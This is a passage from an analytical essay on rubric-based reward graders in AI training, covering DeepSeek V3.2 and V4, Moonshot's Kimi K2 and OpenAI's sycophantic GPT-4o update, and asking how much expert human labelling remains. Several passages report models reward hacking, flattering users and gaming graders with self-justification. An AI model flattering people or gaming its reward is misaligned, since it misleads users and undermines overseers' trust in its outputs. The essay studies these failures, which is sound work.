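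The rubrics may matter a lot, because the models in Rein and colleagues' experiment usually recognised an omission only when given the clinician's criterion. If the same is true of V4, good criteria would help it catch much of what it would otherwise miss. In its description of the grader, DeepSeek doesn't say who writes the rubrics. It claims better performance with only "minimal" human annotation, but gives no figures for the improvement or the amount of annotation.

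V4's last stage uses no grader at all. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for different fields and then had the final model learn from them while writing its own answers. At each token, training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. The loss is

L = Σ w_i × KL(final model ‖ specialist i)

where w_i is the weight of specialist i and KL is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The feedback covers every word, unlike a single score for a whole essay. However, it passes on the specialist's bad habits along with its skill, so a specialist that had learned to please a grader would teach the final model to do the same.

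Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published more about the criteria for its model Kimi K2 in 2025. The company's site for the model, Kimi, describes K2 as its own critic on tasks that can't be verified. K2 first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During training it compared its answers in pairs, using three sets of criteria that people had written:

- **Core criteria** apply to all conversations and cover clarity, natural dialogue and objectivity.
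- **Prohibitions** are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer may not open by praising the user or explain why it is a good answer.
- **Rubrics from Moonshot's data team** cover particular kinds of instruction.

The ban on self-justification targets the habit that Jia and colleagues' writing model learned from a scalar reward. But Moonshot warns that its criteria may favour confident answers even where the truth is uncertain, because they discourage hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. The tenant with the withheld deposit could then get advice that overstates their legal chances of winning.

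Moonshot keeps K2's critic current by training it on new answers to problems that a program can check. This should help the critic recognise faulty reasoning in an essay. It is less likely to help with flat characters or clichéd imagery, because mathematics problems don't involve either. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall in more than 3,000 blind public votes, but those votes covered every kind of request, so the ranking doesn't measure its writing separately.

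OpenAI's posts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update give less detail about training than the Chinese reports do, but more about human checks. The table compares the four accounts. "Not stated" means the information is missing from the developer's description of the reward.

| Model | Who writes the criteria | Who grades | How the grader stays current | Where people check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, including its data team | K2 itself, comparing pairs | Further training on checkable tasks | Public votes after release; during training, not stated |
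| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not stated; each general prompt has its own rubric | A language model | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not stated | The policy itself | It trains together with the policy | "Minimal" annotation, amount not stated |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Not stated | Several reward signals, including user ratings; weights not stated | Not stated | Staff try each model before release |

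Model cards don't supply the missing details. NVIDIA hosts the DeepSeek models, and its cards for V4-Pro and V3.2 list the labelling of the training data as undisclosed. The best-known accounts of Anthropic's training are from 2022, when it released the HH-RLHF comparisons and described replacing human labels on harmlessness with a model's. They predate its reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of what it does now.

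The published recipes use the same kind of grader but give the least detail about who writes the criteria, which makes it hard to tell how much human supervision these models received. A report would describe the data as "rubric-guided" whether experts spent an hour on the rubric or a model drafted it in seconds.

### Keeping the criteria up to date

A grader that improves along with the policy still needs criteria that fit the policy's current faults. *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training models to search for sources and write cited reports, gives each question its own rubric and changes the rubrics during training.

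*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes the instructions for one way of revising grading criteria. A model reads the existing criteria and reports on an agent's failed and successful runs, then proposes new criteria. It prioritizes failures that no existing criterion caught. It also sharpens any criterion that applies to nearly every run, since such a criterion can't separate good runs from bad ones. Each new criterion must describe something that successful runs did and failed runs mostly didn't.

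This requires knowing which runs failed. Whether an agent booked a flight can be checked directly, but sorting a thousand cover letters into successes and failures requires judging their quality. If the old grader does the sorting, the flaws it misses stay hidden, because it counts letters with those flaws as successes. For writing, people would have to identify at least some of the failures, as the two experts did when they complained about GPT-5.5's research questions.

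Changing the criteria can also undo earlier repairs. *Reward Engine* (2026) uses a safeguard from software engineering. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the cases collected so far. This guards against the return of old tricks, which Cai and colleagues saw. It then freezes the reward while a model uses it, so scores from the start and end of a run are comparable. However, a newly discovered trick can keep raising scores until the next revision.

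People and algorithms can also divide the work within a single rubric. Suppose experts give a criterion a high weight, but every answer in a group already meets it. The criterion adds the same amount to each score, so GRPO cancels it out by subtracting the group's mean score. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues) separates how much a criterion matters from how much the policy can currently learn from it. Its method keeps the human weights for evaluation, but during training it shifts the emphasis to criteria the policy can still learn from.

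The idea is sensible, but a similar reweighting backfired in Yang and colleagues' dropout experiments, possibly because it favoured criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. Keeping the human weights for evaluation is therefore the safer part of the proposal. It gives the developer a fixed standard for detecting when the changed training weights cause problems, provided that the grader applying it is not used in training.

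### Who expects what

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a developer that expects graders to become good enough. In 2025 it hoped for a robust reward model, and by 2026 it claimed that a model that reasons about its verdicts could generalise from a small, varied set of human annotations. Developers have an interest in this being true, since skilled labour is expensive and slow. The claim is plausible where reasoning exposes the fault, such as a contradiction in a piece of advice, but DeepSeek's account of the grader offers no evidence that it also holds for judgements of taste.

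Xu and colleagues expect people to remain necessary, but only for a small share of the labels. They argue that a model that improves itself can't overcome gaps in its initial knowledge of a field, and their runs without human labels did stall. They have in mind a company that pays for a customised model and allows only its own experts to see all its data. Microsoft sells such customisation, so it benefits from a method that needs only a little expert time. Their evidence is also old for this field, because they used GPT-4o as the labeller. A current model might need less help with summaries, but someone would still have to state the company's private preferences.

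We have to infer OpenAI's expectation from the promises it made after the April 2025 update. Under those promises, people make the final check on a model, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much they contribute to its training.

The companies that sell human data have the strongest interest in its future, but their claims differ. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, accepts that V4's grader reduces the need for annotation on a large scale, but says that training with it still requires rubric-guided evaluation data. Foody, at Mercor, makes the bolder claim that demand for expert work far exceeds what his company can supply.

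Demand for expert work could grow even if graders replace most labels. If a method like RLTHF cuts the labels needed for each task by 94%, a developer would have to apply it to about 17 times as many tasks to buy as many labels as before. This is conceivable because cheaper training makes it worthwhile to cover more professions and audiences. But experts would make fewer routine comparisons and spend more of their time writing criteria, judging hard cases and doing audits.

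The published recipes support Kili's narrower claim better than they support a general boom. Kimi K2 relied on criteria that people wrote, and V4 on rubrics of unstated origin, but both models did the scoring themselves. The shortage Foody describes may be real, but it doesn't show how many expert hours go into training on writing and advice, because developers also hire experts to build benchmarks and to teach checkable professional tasks.
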